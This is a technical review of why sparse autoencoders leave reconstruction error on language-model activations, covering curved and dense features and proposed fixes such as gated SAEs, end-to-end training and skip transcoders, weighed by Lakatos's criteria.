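| 4 | 18.2% |
| 8 | 5.0% |
| 16 | 1.3% |
| 32 | 0.3% |

Each doubling divides the error by about four, but no finite number of rays brings it to zero. (The days of the week are easier, because seven rays can pass through seven points exactly. But the seven latents, taken one by one, wouldn't reveal that the days form a cycle.)

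Surfaces with more dimensions take many more latents to cover. Halving the distance between neighbouring rays takes twice as many latents on a circle, four times as many on the surface of a ball, and 2<sup>*d*</sup> times as many on a surface with *d* dimensions. If *d* is 20, reducing the squared error to a quarter takes about a million times as many latents. Doubling the number of latents lowers the squared error by only 7%, and such a small improvement would be easy to mistake for a floor on the error.

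With a second active latent, an SAE can reconstruct the circle without error. Four latents pointing up, down, left and right can rebuild any point on it with at most two active. The same method works for any curve in a flat space of a few dimensions, using two latents per dimension. Curvature therefore causes an error only if the SAE can't activate enough latents to cover the flat space containing the curve, or if it reduces its loss more by activating other latents.

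### Common curves and rare concepts

Since an SAE can always improve a curved feature slightly by adding latents, it may do this instead of learning new concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, turned this worry into a model of how an SAE divides its latents. Feature *i* is active on a share *p*<sub>i</sub> of tokens and receives *n*<sub>i</sub> of the SAE's *N* latents. If *L*<sub>i</sub>(*n*<sub>i</sub>) is the loss on that feature when it is active, the total loss is

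$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

If every feature is either on or off, one latent is enough to reconstruct it and a second adds nothing. The best SAE then has one latent for each of the *N* most common features, and a wider SAE also learns rarer ones.

Curved features change this, and the outcome depends on two exponents. The first, α, measures how quickly features become rare: the *i*-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to *i*<sup>−(1+α)</sup>. The second, β, measures how quickly extra latents reduce the loss on a single feature, which falls as *n*<sup>−β</sup>. An optimal SAE places each latent where it lowers the total loss most, so at the optimum one more latent would help every feature equally. The gain from one more latent on feature *i* is proportional to *p*<sub>i</sub>*n*<sub>i</sub><sup>−(1+β)</sup>, and setting these gains equal gives

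$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

When β is larger than α, adding latents to a feature the SAE has already learned soon reduces the loss less than learning a new one. The number of features learned grows in proportion to the SAE's width *N*, and the loss falls as *N*<sup>−α</sup>. When β is smaller than α, the SAE keeps adding latents to the common features. The number of features learned grows only as *N*<sup>(1+β)/(1+α)</sup>, and the loss falls as *N*<sup>−β</sup>. For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an SAE ten times as wide learns five times as many features and has a loss only 11% lower. Even one curved feature can greatly reduce the number of features learned. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved and β was much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million latents learned just 3 million features.

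The total loss follows a power law in both cases, so a scaling curve like the one Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4 can't show whether extra latents are learning new concepts. We would also need to know α and β, which Michaud and colleagues could only estimate roughly. They measured a β of about 0.05 by training SAEs on points from the surfaces of balls with six to eight dimensions. For α, they plotted how often the latents of some Gemma Scope SAEs fire, from most to least active. The slopes were between −0.57 and −0.74, which they took to mean an α of about 0.5 to 0.7.

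That reading seems to be a mistake. The slope is −(1+α) by their definition, which makes α negative and puts the SAEs in the harmless case. Neither reading is reliable, because several latents sharing one curved feature would distort the slope. Their other estimate of α, 0.07 to 0.34, uses the exponents from scaling laws for language models themselves, and they call it highly speculative.

Michaud and colleagues also found a better argument against the harmful case. Real features vary in strength, so their points fill a band around the centre rather than a thin shell. When the researchers let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, their SAEs stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. The SAEs had learned the up–down–left–right solution, which further latents cannot improve.

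The latent directions in Gemma Scope's SAEs support the same conclusion. If many latents covered one small curve, their directions would be nearly identical, but few latents had a neighbour that close. In one SAE that Michaud and colleagues examined closely, the nearest neighbour of each latent that did have one was dead. The model's main weakness is that it assumes different features occupy spaces at right angles to one another, which superposition rules out.

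### How real SAEs handle curves

Bhalla and colleagues tested how SAEs represent the curves they had found in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained SAEs of five designs, with L0 values of 64, 128 and 256, and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each curve, they added latents one at a time, choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. If an SAE had learned the compact solution, a handful of latents would have been enough. Instead, the explained variance levelled off only after the number of latents was well above the number of dimensions the curve occupies.

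They call this dilution. The SAE covers the curve with many overlapping latents, rather than spanning it with a small fixed group or giving each stretch its own latent. To represent calendar years, most SAEs learned some latents that fire every ten years, for the last digit, and others that carry information about the decade. Curves therefore take more latents than they need, as Michaud and colleagues feared, but nothing here suggests that they take thousands each, as in the harmful case Michaud and colleagues describe.

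Bhalla and colleagues tested how L0 affects TopK SAEs, using artificial activations built from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, in 128 dimensions. The SAEs found compact groups of latents best when L0 was about four. At lower L0, unrelated shapes shared latents, and at higher L0, redundant latents fired on each point. Real features differ in dimension and in how many occur together, so no single L0 is likely to suit all of them.

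A curve diluted across many latents may still be in them, even if no single latent reveals it. Bhalla and colleagues used the Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets, to find latents that belong together. The model estimates whether two latents tend to fire together or exclude each other after allowing for all the others. The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a curve nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error in scientific text. Comparing the latents' directions did not group them correctly. Bhalla and colleagues still regard the method as a workaround, because many latents respond to a mixture of things and blur the groups.

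These results separate inaccurate reconstruction from misleading explanation. If a curved feature is spread over many latents, the reconstruction can be accurate even if a latent-by-latent explanation is misleading. The reconstruction error contains only the part of the curve that the latents don't cover.

### The geometric wall

In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) link curvature directly to the error. They measured the error of 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and asked whether the shape of a layer's activations predicts how much a wider dictionary helps there.

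They described the shape with four measures, of which intrinsic dimension and curvature matter most. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways a point can move while staying within the cloud of activations. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, even if its points take many numbers to write down. They measured curvature by making a flat fit to each activation's 30 nearest neighbours and another to its 200 nearest, then calculating how much more of the variance the second fit missed. The other two measures were how fast the best flat fit rotates between neighbouring points and how much the intrinsic dimension varies from place to place. They measured shape and error on different documents so that quirks of particular tokens couldn't make the two appear related.

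For each layer, Zaher and colleagues then estimated the exponent with which the error falls as the width grows, at an L0 of 50. Most layers have SAEs of only two widths, which is too few to show whether the error is levelling off towards a floor, so they fitted a power law with no floor to every layer. Curvature alone explained 98% of the variation in this exponent across the layers of the 2B model and 93% in the 9B model. Wider dictionaries reduced the error less in more curved layers. A formula fitted to one model also predicted the exponents of the other, with an R² of at least 0.92.

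Curvature rises with depth in the early layers, so it might only be a proxy for a layer's position in the network. To check, Zaher and colleagues held out blocks of adjacent layers, dropped the layer on each side of each block, and predicted the exponents of the held-out layers. An R² below zero means the prediction was worse than guessing the average.

| Predictor | 2B, all layers | 2B, held-out blocks | 9B, all layers | 9B, held-out blocks |
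|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic function of depth | 0.93 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Flexible curve (spline) in depth | 0.99 | −1.16 | 0.99 | −0.86 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Curvature | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Dimension and curvature | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The geometric measures did much better on the held-out blocks than polynomials and splines, but those are known to fill large gaps badly, so they are weak baselines. Geometry couldn't predict what remained after Zaher and colleagues removed everything the spline could explain, and depth couldn't predict what remained after they removed what geometry could explain.

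The exponents of neighbouring layers are also highly correlated (at least 0.96), so the 68 layers amount to far fewer independent observations. To account for this, Zaher and colleagues shifted the exponents along the layers and checked how well they matched the geometry at each offset. In both models, the match was best at the true alignment. The p-values were 0.038 for the 2B model and 0.024 for the 9B model, the lowest possible with so few offsets.

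They generated 150 artificial surfaces in 128 dimensions, varying intrinsic dimension and curvature independently to separate their effects. They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on each surface, at five widths from 256 to 4,096. Among the curved surfaces with at least seven dimensions, dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell with width, and curvature alone explained 9%. Dimension explained 23% of the variation in the error left at the largest width, and curvature explained 51%. On 13 flat surfaces, the error was below 0.002%. So dimension mainly determines how slowly the error falls as the dictionary widens, as in the covering example, and curvature mainly determines how much error remains.

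A power law fitted to a curve that is approaching a floor gives too small an exponent, so curvature may predict the exponent in the Gemma result because it raises the floor. Six layers, three in each model, had SAEs of enough widths to fit a floor. At the three 2B layers, the exponent fell from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature rose, but it stayed between 0.38 and 0.40 once Zaher and colleagues included a floor in the fit. In both models, the layers with higher dimension and curvature had higher floors. Three layers can come in six orders, so this match would occur by chance in both models about once in 36 times, and Zaher and colleagues call it only suggestive.

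The fitted floors are also less reliable because undertrained SAEs produce the same flattening. Zaher and colleagues estimate that the million-latent Gemma Scope SAEs received about a quarter of the training tokens they needed. They filtered out the points that didn't fit a scaling law, mostly at the two largest widths.

They argue that curvature leaves some error at any width if L0 is smaller than *d* + *d*(*d* + 1)/2, the number of directions needed to follow a surface of intrinsic dimension *d* and its first-order bending around a point. At the six layers, *d* is about 15 to 26, so this number is 135 to 377, well above an L0 of 50. But the error they describe grows with the squared distance from the point where a flat piece touches the surface, and adding pieces shrinks that distance. On the circle, the error with one active latent falls towards zero as width grows. Their conclusion more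 carefully describes the wall as a residual that extra width reduces only slowly at trainable sizes, and leaves open what happens at larger ones.

The measured curvature may also not come from curved features. Suppose activations were exactly sparse sums of straight directions. An activation's 30 nearest neighbours would mostly share its active features and lie in one flat space, while its 200 nearest would include points with other active features, which lie in other flat spaces. A flat fit would be worse for the larger group, as it would be on a curved surface. So these regressions could measure some curvature even if the strong linear hypothesis were true of Gemma. The experiments on artificial surfaces don't settle this, because each SAE there had a single smooth surface to learn and no superposition.

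### Latents that are almost always active

Some latents violate the sparsity assumption instead. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) studies dense latents, defined as those active on more than 10% of tokens. Many researchers had suspected that these were side effects of training.

To test this, Sun and her co-authors took an SAE at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, erased the space spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on the result. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead erased the space spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents reappeared. Training for longer didn't remove them. The dense latents therefore come from something in the activations. This matches the dense component in Engels and colleagues' model of the error, except that here the SAE captures it.

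Most of the densest latents came in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Each pair represents a single line, one latent for each side, because a latent's strength can't be negative. Sun and colleagues could attach a function to some of them:

- In early layers, many track how far the current token is from the start of a sentence or paragraph.
- Others respond to nouns, verbs and other words that carry meaning.
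- Near the output, one group affects how confident the model is in its prediction, and another promotes or suppresses next tokens that begin with a particular letter.

It makes sense for a model to keep information such as position in the sentence always active, since it matters to every prediction.

Dense latents in the middle layers are harder to reconcile with the theory. One pair seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from a search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When Sun and colleagues steered the model along such directions, the text it wrote usually shifted towards the topic the latent had marked in that passage. A language model judge could rarely match the new text to the latent's meaning in other passages. It gave a verdict of "unclear" in 53–80% of those cases, compared with 2–5% for the same passage. If these directions act as slots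 for whatever the current topic is, they have no fixed meaning. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that the directions have an abstract meaning nobody has identified.

Researchers have explained fewer than half of the dense latents. Some of the rest may be mixtures of sparse features, and the latents may span the right space without matching the directions the model uses.

### What the linear hypothesis can concede

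Defenders of the linear representation hypothesis can weaken it to fit the evidence, for example by dropping the claim that every concept is a single, rarely active direction, but they lose something with each concession.

The simplest way to keep the hypothesis is to limit it to networks with plenty of hidden dimensions, which excludes the onions. The evidence for onions comes from small recurrent networks copying sequences, and larger networks given the same task used directions. But the hypothesis would then no longer follow from how networks compute in general. Someone would have to check it for each kind of network, and a low FVU wouldn't be enough, because onion layers can hold very little variance.

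Allowing for dense directions also changes the sparse account fairly little, as long as there are few of them. The share of dense latents that Sun and colleagues assigned to letters implies about 100 dense latents at layer 25, which could span at most about 100 of the activation's 2,304 dimensions. An SAE could represent these separately and treat the rest as sparse. But an SAE relies on sparsity to pick out the right strengths, so the more of an activation is dense, the less reason there is to think the SAE's decomposition is the model's own, even when the reconstruction is good.

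Multidimensional features require a larger revision. Michaud and colleagues assume that each feature has its own small subspace and that an activation is the sum of the few features present. Bhalla and colleagues let each feature be a curved surface, which makes the ordinary hypothesis the special case where every surface is a straight ray. Both versions can accommodate the days of the week, and both keep the idea that features combine by addition, which Olah considers the deeper claim.

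Curved representations could also explain two problems with SAEs. SAEs trained from different starting points learn different latents, and Bhalla and colleagues point out that two SAEs could cover the same curve with different sets of latents. Pushing a model along one latent often has unreliable effects, perhaps because moving in a straight line takes the activation off the curve. If this is right, groups of latents should trace out the same curves in every training run, even where the individual latents differ.

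Under the revised hypothesis, the latent is no longer the unit of explanation. Someone has to work out which latents belong together before a list of active latents can show which concepts are present. The hypothesis also needs a rule for what counts as one feature. Without one, the whole activation could be called a single feature with 2,304 dimensions, and the hypothesis would be true of any network. Under the rule in the 2024 paper on circular features, a multidimensional feature counts only if it can't be split into parts that vary independently or never occur together. Bhalla and colleagues' version needs a similar limit, since a surface with enough bends can pass through any set of points.

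The fallback is the weak version of the hypothesis, that *some* features are directions. The evidence for it is good, but SAEs make it look more direct than it is. An SAE returns directions whatever the data contain, and *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) argues more generally that methods which assume a fixed geometry produce latents that mirror the assumption. Support therefore has to come from experiments that change a direction and observe the predicted effect on the model.

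The weak version is compatible with any amount of reconstruction error, so even an SAE that leaves half the variance unexplained doesn't refute it. The weak version is enough for someone who only uses SAEs to look for features, but not for an auditor. To satisfy the auditor, a defender has to say how much of what the model uses consists of sparse directions. The increase in loss from splicing in the SAE's reconstruction then becomes evidence. The claim that sparse directions make up nearly all of what the model uses is hard to square with how much splicing degraded GPT-4.

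## Which repairs have reduced the error, and what new findings did they predict?

Researchers have tried five main ways of lowering the reconstruction error or the damage it does, and each gives up a different assumption of the original SAE. Some gains are large. In GPT-2 small, for example, training the SAE on the model's output more than halved the loss added by splicing in its reconstructions, for the same number of active latents. But Lakatos thought that defenders of a theory can nearly always patch it, so he also required a repair to follow from the programme's own ideas and to make new predictions, some of which turn out to be true. By these tests, the best repairs are those that bring an SAE closer to what the model does with an activation, and the worst is adapting the model to suit the SAE.

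### Activation functions that stop shrinkage

The encoder in the original SAE has to identify which latents are present and estimate how strong they are. The penalty on latent strengths helps with the first task by pushing weak candidates to zero, but in the second it only causes shrinkage.

In 2024, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, gave the two jobs to separate parts of the encoder. Their Gated SAE computes a gate score *g*<sub>i</sub> and a magnitude *m*<sub>i</sub> for each latent, and sets the latent's strength to

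$$z_i = \mathbf{1}[g_i > 0]\cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(m_i)$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the gate score is positive and 0 otherwise. The penalty applies only to the gate scores, so nothing pushes the magnitudes down. An on–off switch gives training no slope to follow, however, so the gate would never learn which latents are useful. The loss therefore has an extra term, which makes the SAE rebuild the activation a second time from the gate scores alone, using a frozen copy of the decoder. The gate and the magnitude share their weights up to a scale and a bias, which makes the design equivalent to JumpReLU.

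Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated SAEs with ordinary ones on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. They gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more latents so that both took the same compute to train. With the same average number of active latents, the Gated SAEs recovered more of the model's loss, and at many places in the models they recovered as much as the ordinary SAEs with only half as many. Their reconstructions also had the right length, while those of the ordinary SAEs were too short.

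Shrinkage accounts for little of this gain. When the team froze a trained ordinary SAE and learned only a new scale and shift for each latent, the shrinkage disappeared, but most of the gap to the Gated SAE remained. Gao and colleagues kept the latents that an SAE had chosen for each token and solved for the best strengths. The strengths rose on average in ordinary SAEs but not in TopK ones, as the shrinkage account predicts. However, the better strengths closed only part of the gap between the two designs. The penalty had apparently led the ordinary SAEs to learn worse directions as well as strengths that were too small.

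This repair passes Lakatos's tests in a small way. Rajamanoharan and colleagues argued that the penalty could distort the directions, and their experiment supported this. The change also fits the programme's ideas well. Under the sparse hypothesis, few features are present at a time, but their strengths need not have a small sum, so the penalty on strengths was only a convenient substitute for a penalty on the number of features. A supporter of the hypothesis can say that a purer version of it fitted the data better, as it should if the hypothesis is true.

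A sceptic can reply that a better-chosen loss would fit almost any data better, including data with no real features, so the finding is about SAEs rather than language models. The repair also didn't remove the error floor, since Gao and colleagues fitted their floor of 0.177 to TopK SAEs, which don't shrink anything.

When Gao and colleagues raised *k* after training their TopK SAEs, the error kept falling slightly past the training value, but then became substantially worse. If the latents were the model's own features, letting a few more of them activate should improve the reconstruction, or at least not hurt it. They describe the result as a sort of overfitting to *k*. Adding a second loss term for a larger *k* fixed it, but made reconstruction slightly worse at the original *k*.

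### Training on the model's output

A component of the activation can have a large variance but hardly any influence on the model's predictions. Ordinary SAE training still uses latents to represent it, because the loss counts only variance. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, therefore stopped assuming that a good SAE must reconstruct the activation accurately. They inserted the SAE into the language model, froze the language model's weights, and trained the SAE to minimize the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the SAE, along with a sparsity penalty.

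An SAE trained this way could produce the right predictions by using, for example, a transformation in a later layer that the intact model never uses on such text. Braun and colleagues therefore trained a second version whose loss also includes the squared error at every later layer. Neither version has to match the activation at the SAE's own layer.

The table compares three of their SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, chosen because their splice costs are similar.

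| Trained to match | Active latents (L0) | Latents in use | Splice cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

At equal L0, splicing in either new kind of SAE raised the model's loss by less than 45% as much as splicing in an ordinary SAE. The new kinds took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but the ordinary SAEs didn't noticeably improve when given twice as much data or two-thirds more latents.

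This repair led to a finding about the language model itself. Suppose some latents in ordinary SAEs represent information that the language model doesn't use. An SAE trained to preserve the model's output should then need fewer active latents and fewer latents overall, and should split features less. It did need fewer of both, and its latents were less similar to one another, which is consistent with less splitting. Much of the variance in GPT-2's activations therefore seems to matter little for its predictions. The change also suits the research programme, which aims to find the features that the model uses.

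The version trained only on the output, however, had much larger errors at every later layer than the ordinary SAE, so the model was reaching similar predictions by a different path. Two runs from different random starting points also learned quite different latents. Many sets of latents can evidently produce similar output, which makes it harder to identify a single correct set of features. The version also trained to match later layers had errors there close to the ordinary SAE's, and its latents were similar from run to run.

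Training an SAE on the model's output also means that the model's behaviour can no longer serve as an independent check, which is why Bricken and colleagues valued the ordinary loss. Braun and colleagues answered this objection by saying that researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance anyway, so it makes sense to optimize for it directly. That is reasonable as advice about design, but a small increase in the model's loss when such an SAE is spliced in no longer confirms anything about the SAE.

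#### A short fine-tune

A short fine-tuning stage gives most of the benefit of end-to-end training. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained SAEs in the ordinary way for most of 500 million tokens, then used a loss that combines the activation and the output for the last 25 million. He rescaled the output term on every batch so that neither term dominated. This closed 20–50% of the gap in loss between the spliced and the intact model. On Gemma 2 2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training with 40, 80 or 160 active latents, in about half the time, but did worse with 20.

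Karvonen also found that the gains from different fixes overlap. Adapting the language model reduced the extra loss from splicing in the SAE, and so did inserting a small layer after the SAE, but once the SAE had been fine-tuned, the extra layer brought almost no further improvement. A rank-2 change to the SAE's weights, which can act along only two directions, captured more than half of the benefit of fine-tuning all of them. He infers that SAEs trained only on the activation share one simple, easily corrected error.

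He doesn't identify the error. The dominant direction that Delisle and Tan studied is an obvious candidate, but in every model except Qwen, their bypass reduced the increase in loss from splicing in the autoencoder's reconstructions by at most 11%. The result is also partly discouraging, since the fixes seem to have the same limit. Half or more of the increase remains after the fine-tune, and the extra layer barely reduces what is left.

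Whether the latents became more useful depends on the test. Karvonen ran his fine-tuned SAEs through SAEBench, whose tasks include finding a concept with a single latent and changing one fact about a city, such as its country, without disturbing others, such as its language. SAEs with the standard activity penalty improved on both tasks but got worse at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier. The changes in TopK SAEs were smaller and less consistent. SAEs with full end-to-end training had similar splice costs but did notably worse on several tasks. Braun and colleagues had found no loss of interpretability when a language model wrote and tested explanations of the latents. The results probably differ because the tests measure different things. Karvonen adds that the benchmark may favour tidy latents over those the model actually uses.

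### Adapting the model to the SAE

Chen and colleagues kept the SAE fixed and changed the language model with low-rank adaptation. This method freezes each weight matrix *W* and adds the product of two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, so the layer computes (*W* + *AB*)*x* instead of *Wx*. They trained only *A* and *B*, on 15 million tokens, to bring the spliced model's predictions closer to the original's. The added matrices had at most 3% as many parameters as the model. For SAEs without a fixed number of active latents, they adapted only the layers after the SAE, because adapting earlier layers could have changed how many latents switch on.

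Adaptation closed 30–55% of the gap in loss but recovered a smaller share of the model's ability to answer questions. The table shows percent accuracy on MMLU, an exam-style test.

| Model | Intact | Spliced | Spliced and adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.3 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0 | 64.2 | 65.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72.1 | 70.9 | 71.3 |

The adapted models regained between a quarter and a third of the lost accuracy, though the largest model's gain was within statistical error. Loss improved overall but worsened on 37% of tokens.

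This repair fits the programme least, because SAEs are supposed to explain a given network, and Chen and colleagues changed the network so that the SAE would explain it better. They acknowledge that this won't be acceptable for every purpose. The repair also didn't rest on any new claim about how models represent things, so there was little to confirm. One useful lead was that adapting only the layer right after the SAE gave 88% of the benefit of adapting all the later layers. This suggested that the fix is simple, as did Karvonen's results two months later.

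The best defence of the method is that inserting an SAE already alters the model being studied, and adaptation brings it closer to the original. After adaptation, activations in later layers were slightly closer to the original model's, and with the SAE removed, the adapted models scored within about a point of the originals on MMLU.

A developer could also deploy the adapted model with the SAE in place. The later layers would then receive only the SAE's reconstruction from its latents, so an auditor would have no error vector to account for at that layer. For Gemma 2 27B, the MMLU score would drop by about 0.8 points. This would solve the auditor's problem by changing the deployed model, but it wouldn't show whether the original model represents things as the SAE assumes.

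### Dense paths and predictions across layers

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, built something close to the dense channel that Engels and colleagues had proposed. They started from the transcoder, a relative of the SAE that reads the *input* of a model component, usually a feed-forward layer, and predicts its output. (An SAE would read the output and rebuild it.) Their skip transcoder adds a matrix that bypasses the latents:

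$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{skip}\,x + b_2$$

For inputs close to a given one, a feed-forward layer acts like a linear function whose output can change in many independent directions. The output of a transcoder with 32 active latents can change in at most 32, so the extra matrix adds directions that the latents can't provide.

The table shows the percentage increase in the model's loss when each design's output replaced that of a feed-forward layer. Paulo and colleagues reported results for ordinary transcoders only on the smallest model.

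| Model and active latents | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 32 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M, 64 | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M, 32 | 0.49 | – | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 32 | 1.50 | – | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 32 | 1.60 | – | 0.53 |

The skip transcoder increased the model's loss less than the SAE did in every case: 12% less in Pythia-410M and 67% less in Gemma 2 2B. In Pythia-160M, where the effects can be separated, this improvement came from the dense matrix, because the ordinary transcoder did worse than the SAE. The ordinary transcoder also did worse with 64 active latents than with 32, which suggests that some of these figures are noisy. When Llama 3.1 70B used its own explanations of the latents to guess which texts would activate them, it was right 70.2% of the time for the SAE, 78.7% for the transcoder and 80.9% for the skip transcoder.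 Most of this gain therefore came from predicting the layer's output from its input, not from the dense matrix.

#### What a dense path concedes

There is a fairly good case that the dense path is progress. Its design rests on outside evidence for dense material, from Engels and colleagues' study of the error and Sun and colleagues' work on dense latents. It also implied a prediction that could have failed, that having the dense path carry this material instead of the latents would lower the error without making the latents harder to explain. In all five comparisons, the loss fell and the explanations were at least as good as the SAE's.

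But adding a dense path means accepting that the computation isn't wholly sparse, and nothing limits how many dimensions this path uses. In Gemma 2 2B its matrix is 2,304 by 2,304, so it could carry something in every dimension. Paulo and colleagues left the analysis of what it carries to future work. Some of what used to be in the error is now in the matrix, still unexplained. It is easier to study there, because the matrix applies the same linear rule to every token and researchers can study it once, while an error vector has to be examined token by token.

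They also point out that adding the identity matrix to the skip path turns a skip transcoder into one for the residual stream. Everything from earlier layers then passes through unchanged. This improves the reconstruction, but an auditor learns nothing from it about the part that passed through.

#### Where the sparse hypothesis is true by design

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares SAEs and transcoders in a model where the right answer is known. Each output of the model's feed-forward layers is a sum of a few vectors from a fixed list, with non-negative coefficients, so an SAE with one latent per vector could represent the outputs perfectly. Yet transcoders did better than SAEs on every metric in every configuration, even though a transcoder isn't given the output it has to predict.

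A likely reason is that the layer's input determines which vectors it uses, so the selection is easy to read from the input. The output is the sum of the selected vectors, and an SAE has to work backwards from that sum.

SAEs fell short even in a model for which the sparse hypothesis is true, so their shortfall in Gemma or GPT-4 doesn't by itself show that the hypothesis is false there. This is some of the best evidence that the error is a puzzle rather than a refutation. It doesn't show that the hypothesis is true of Gemma or GPT-4, though, and real feed-forward layers may be much less tidy than that model's.

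#### Removing what earlier layers predict

*ReSAE* applies a similar idea between layers. Much of the residual stream at one layer is carried forward from earlier ones, so SAEs at several layers relearn the same content. A ReSAE predicts the later activation linearly from the earlier one, subtracts that prediction before training, and adds it back in the full reconstruction.

On Pythia-1.4B, with SAEs at four layers, ReSAEs explained less of the variance than ordinary SAEs (78–86% versus 82–90%) but kept the model's loss lower when each SAE received intact activations. In a more realistic test, later SAEs received activations that earlier splices had already changed. There, ReSAEs did better with 160 or 320 active latents, but ordinary SAEs did better with the fewest. On Gemma 2 9B, ReSAEs roughly halved the loss added by splicing in this test, from 1.59–2.37 nats to 0.74–1.09, depending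 on how far apart the layers were.

A ReSAE can explain less variance and still give better predictions because it first subtracts the part of its input that the linear map predicts from an earlier splice. This remainder is closer to what the ReSAE was trained on than an ordinary SAE's input is to its own training data.

The linear map here is dense, but in a splice it acts on the previous layer's reconstruction, which is a sum of latents. Unlike in a skip transcoder, nothing bypasses the latents. However, the reconstruction at the fourth layer depends on latents at all four layers, so up to four times as many latents contribute to it as in an ordinary SAE with the same *k*. The active latents at one layer also contribute to the reconstructions at later layers.

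ReSAE does well on Lakatos's tests. The idea behind it comes from the programme's own picture of a transformer, in which the residual stream is a running sum. This led the researchers to expect less duplication between latents and better behaviour when they spliced several layers together. They found less duplication in both Gemma and Pythia. Behaviour improved throughout in Gemma, but in Pythia only with enough active latents. One clear negative result was that, on Pythia, deleting ReSAE latents usually removed a misleading correlation from a classifier less effectively than deleting ordinary SAE latents did. Some of Karvonen's fine-tuned SAEs also got worse at this task.

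### Dictionaries with other shapes of feature

The repairs so far keep each latent as a single direction. Two newer kinds of SAE, from 2025 and 2026, change either that or how the encoder finds the latents.

A block-sparse SAE activates small groups of directions together and limits the number of active groups. This design follows directly from the revised hypothesis that each feature has its own small subspace. On the circle, four separate latents with one active at a time leave 18.2% of the variance unexplained. One block of two perpendicular directions, with strengths that can be positive or negative, reconstructs every point exactly and counts as a single active block.

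The block approach also makes predictions that could fail. A block's size should match the number of dimensions its feature has, so the days of the week should need a block of two, and a block of ten would count against the idea. Blocks should also recur between training runs even where single latents don't. Bhalla and colleagues found groups among ordinary latents, which gives some early support, but they had to look for them after training. Learning the blocks during training might produce cleaner groups, or it might produce blocks that mix unrelated features.

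A matching-pursuit SAE still gives each latent a single direction, but its encoder selects latents one at a time, as gradient pursuit does, instead of computing them all in one step. It subtracts each latent's contribution before choosing the next, so it can decode onion representations and reduce interference between overlapping directions.

Step-by-step methods may reduce the error only modestly, as Engels and colleagues found when they tried gradient pursuit on an existing SAE. They also fit the programme awkwardly because they may find features that the model itself can't access, a worry Bricken and colleagues raised. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also object that these methods have no explicit encoder weights, which some ways of tracing circuits need.

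### Can a perfect reconstruction be empty?

All of these repairs assume that a lower error, or a lower splice cost, is an improvement. Gao and colleagues' infinitely wide dictionary shows that this isn't always true. It has no error, but it explains the model's state on a given token only by identifying which latent is on. Since that latent is on almost nowhere else, the explanation helps with almost no other token.

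Each way of loosening an SAE has an empty solution of this kind.

| What the designer relaxes | A perfect reconstruction that explains nothing |
|---|---|
| The width | One latent for every possible activation |
| The number of active latents | Two latents for each number in the activation |
| The ban on a dense path | An SAE's path copies the activation, and no latent is needed |
| The size of a block | One block with as many directions as the activation has numbers |

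No real SAE is close to these extremes, but widening a dictionary loosens the bottleneck, as Gao and colleagues warned. Choosing 128 latents out of 131,072 takes about 1,460 bits per token. Choosing 128 out of 16.8 million takes about 2,360, because each choice needs seven more bits. Some of the fall in reconstruction error on GPT-4 between those widths must come from the extra 900 bits.

The repairs can be sorted by whether they loosen the bottleneck. Gated SAEs, TopK, training on the output and adapting the model all lower the error or the splice cost at a fixed width and L0, so none of their gain comes from a looser bottleneck. Skip transcoders, ReSAEs and block-sparse SAEs do loosen it, so their gains should be discounted, though nobody can yet say precisely by how much. But a tight bottleneck isn't enough to make the latents meaningful. SAEs trained only on the output were sparser than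 ordinary SAEs with the same splice cost, and still learned different latents in every run.

Better evidence comes from tests that a dictionary of meaningless latents would fail. Gao and colleagues deleted latents one at a time in GPT-2 small. Each deletion changed the scores of the equivalent of 10–14% of possible next tokens, compared with 60% when they deleted one channel of the residual stream. Their larger SAEs were also generally better at finding concepts chosen in advance, which would be odd if the added latents only helped the SAEs memorize activations.

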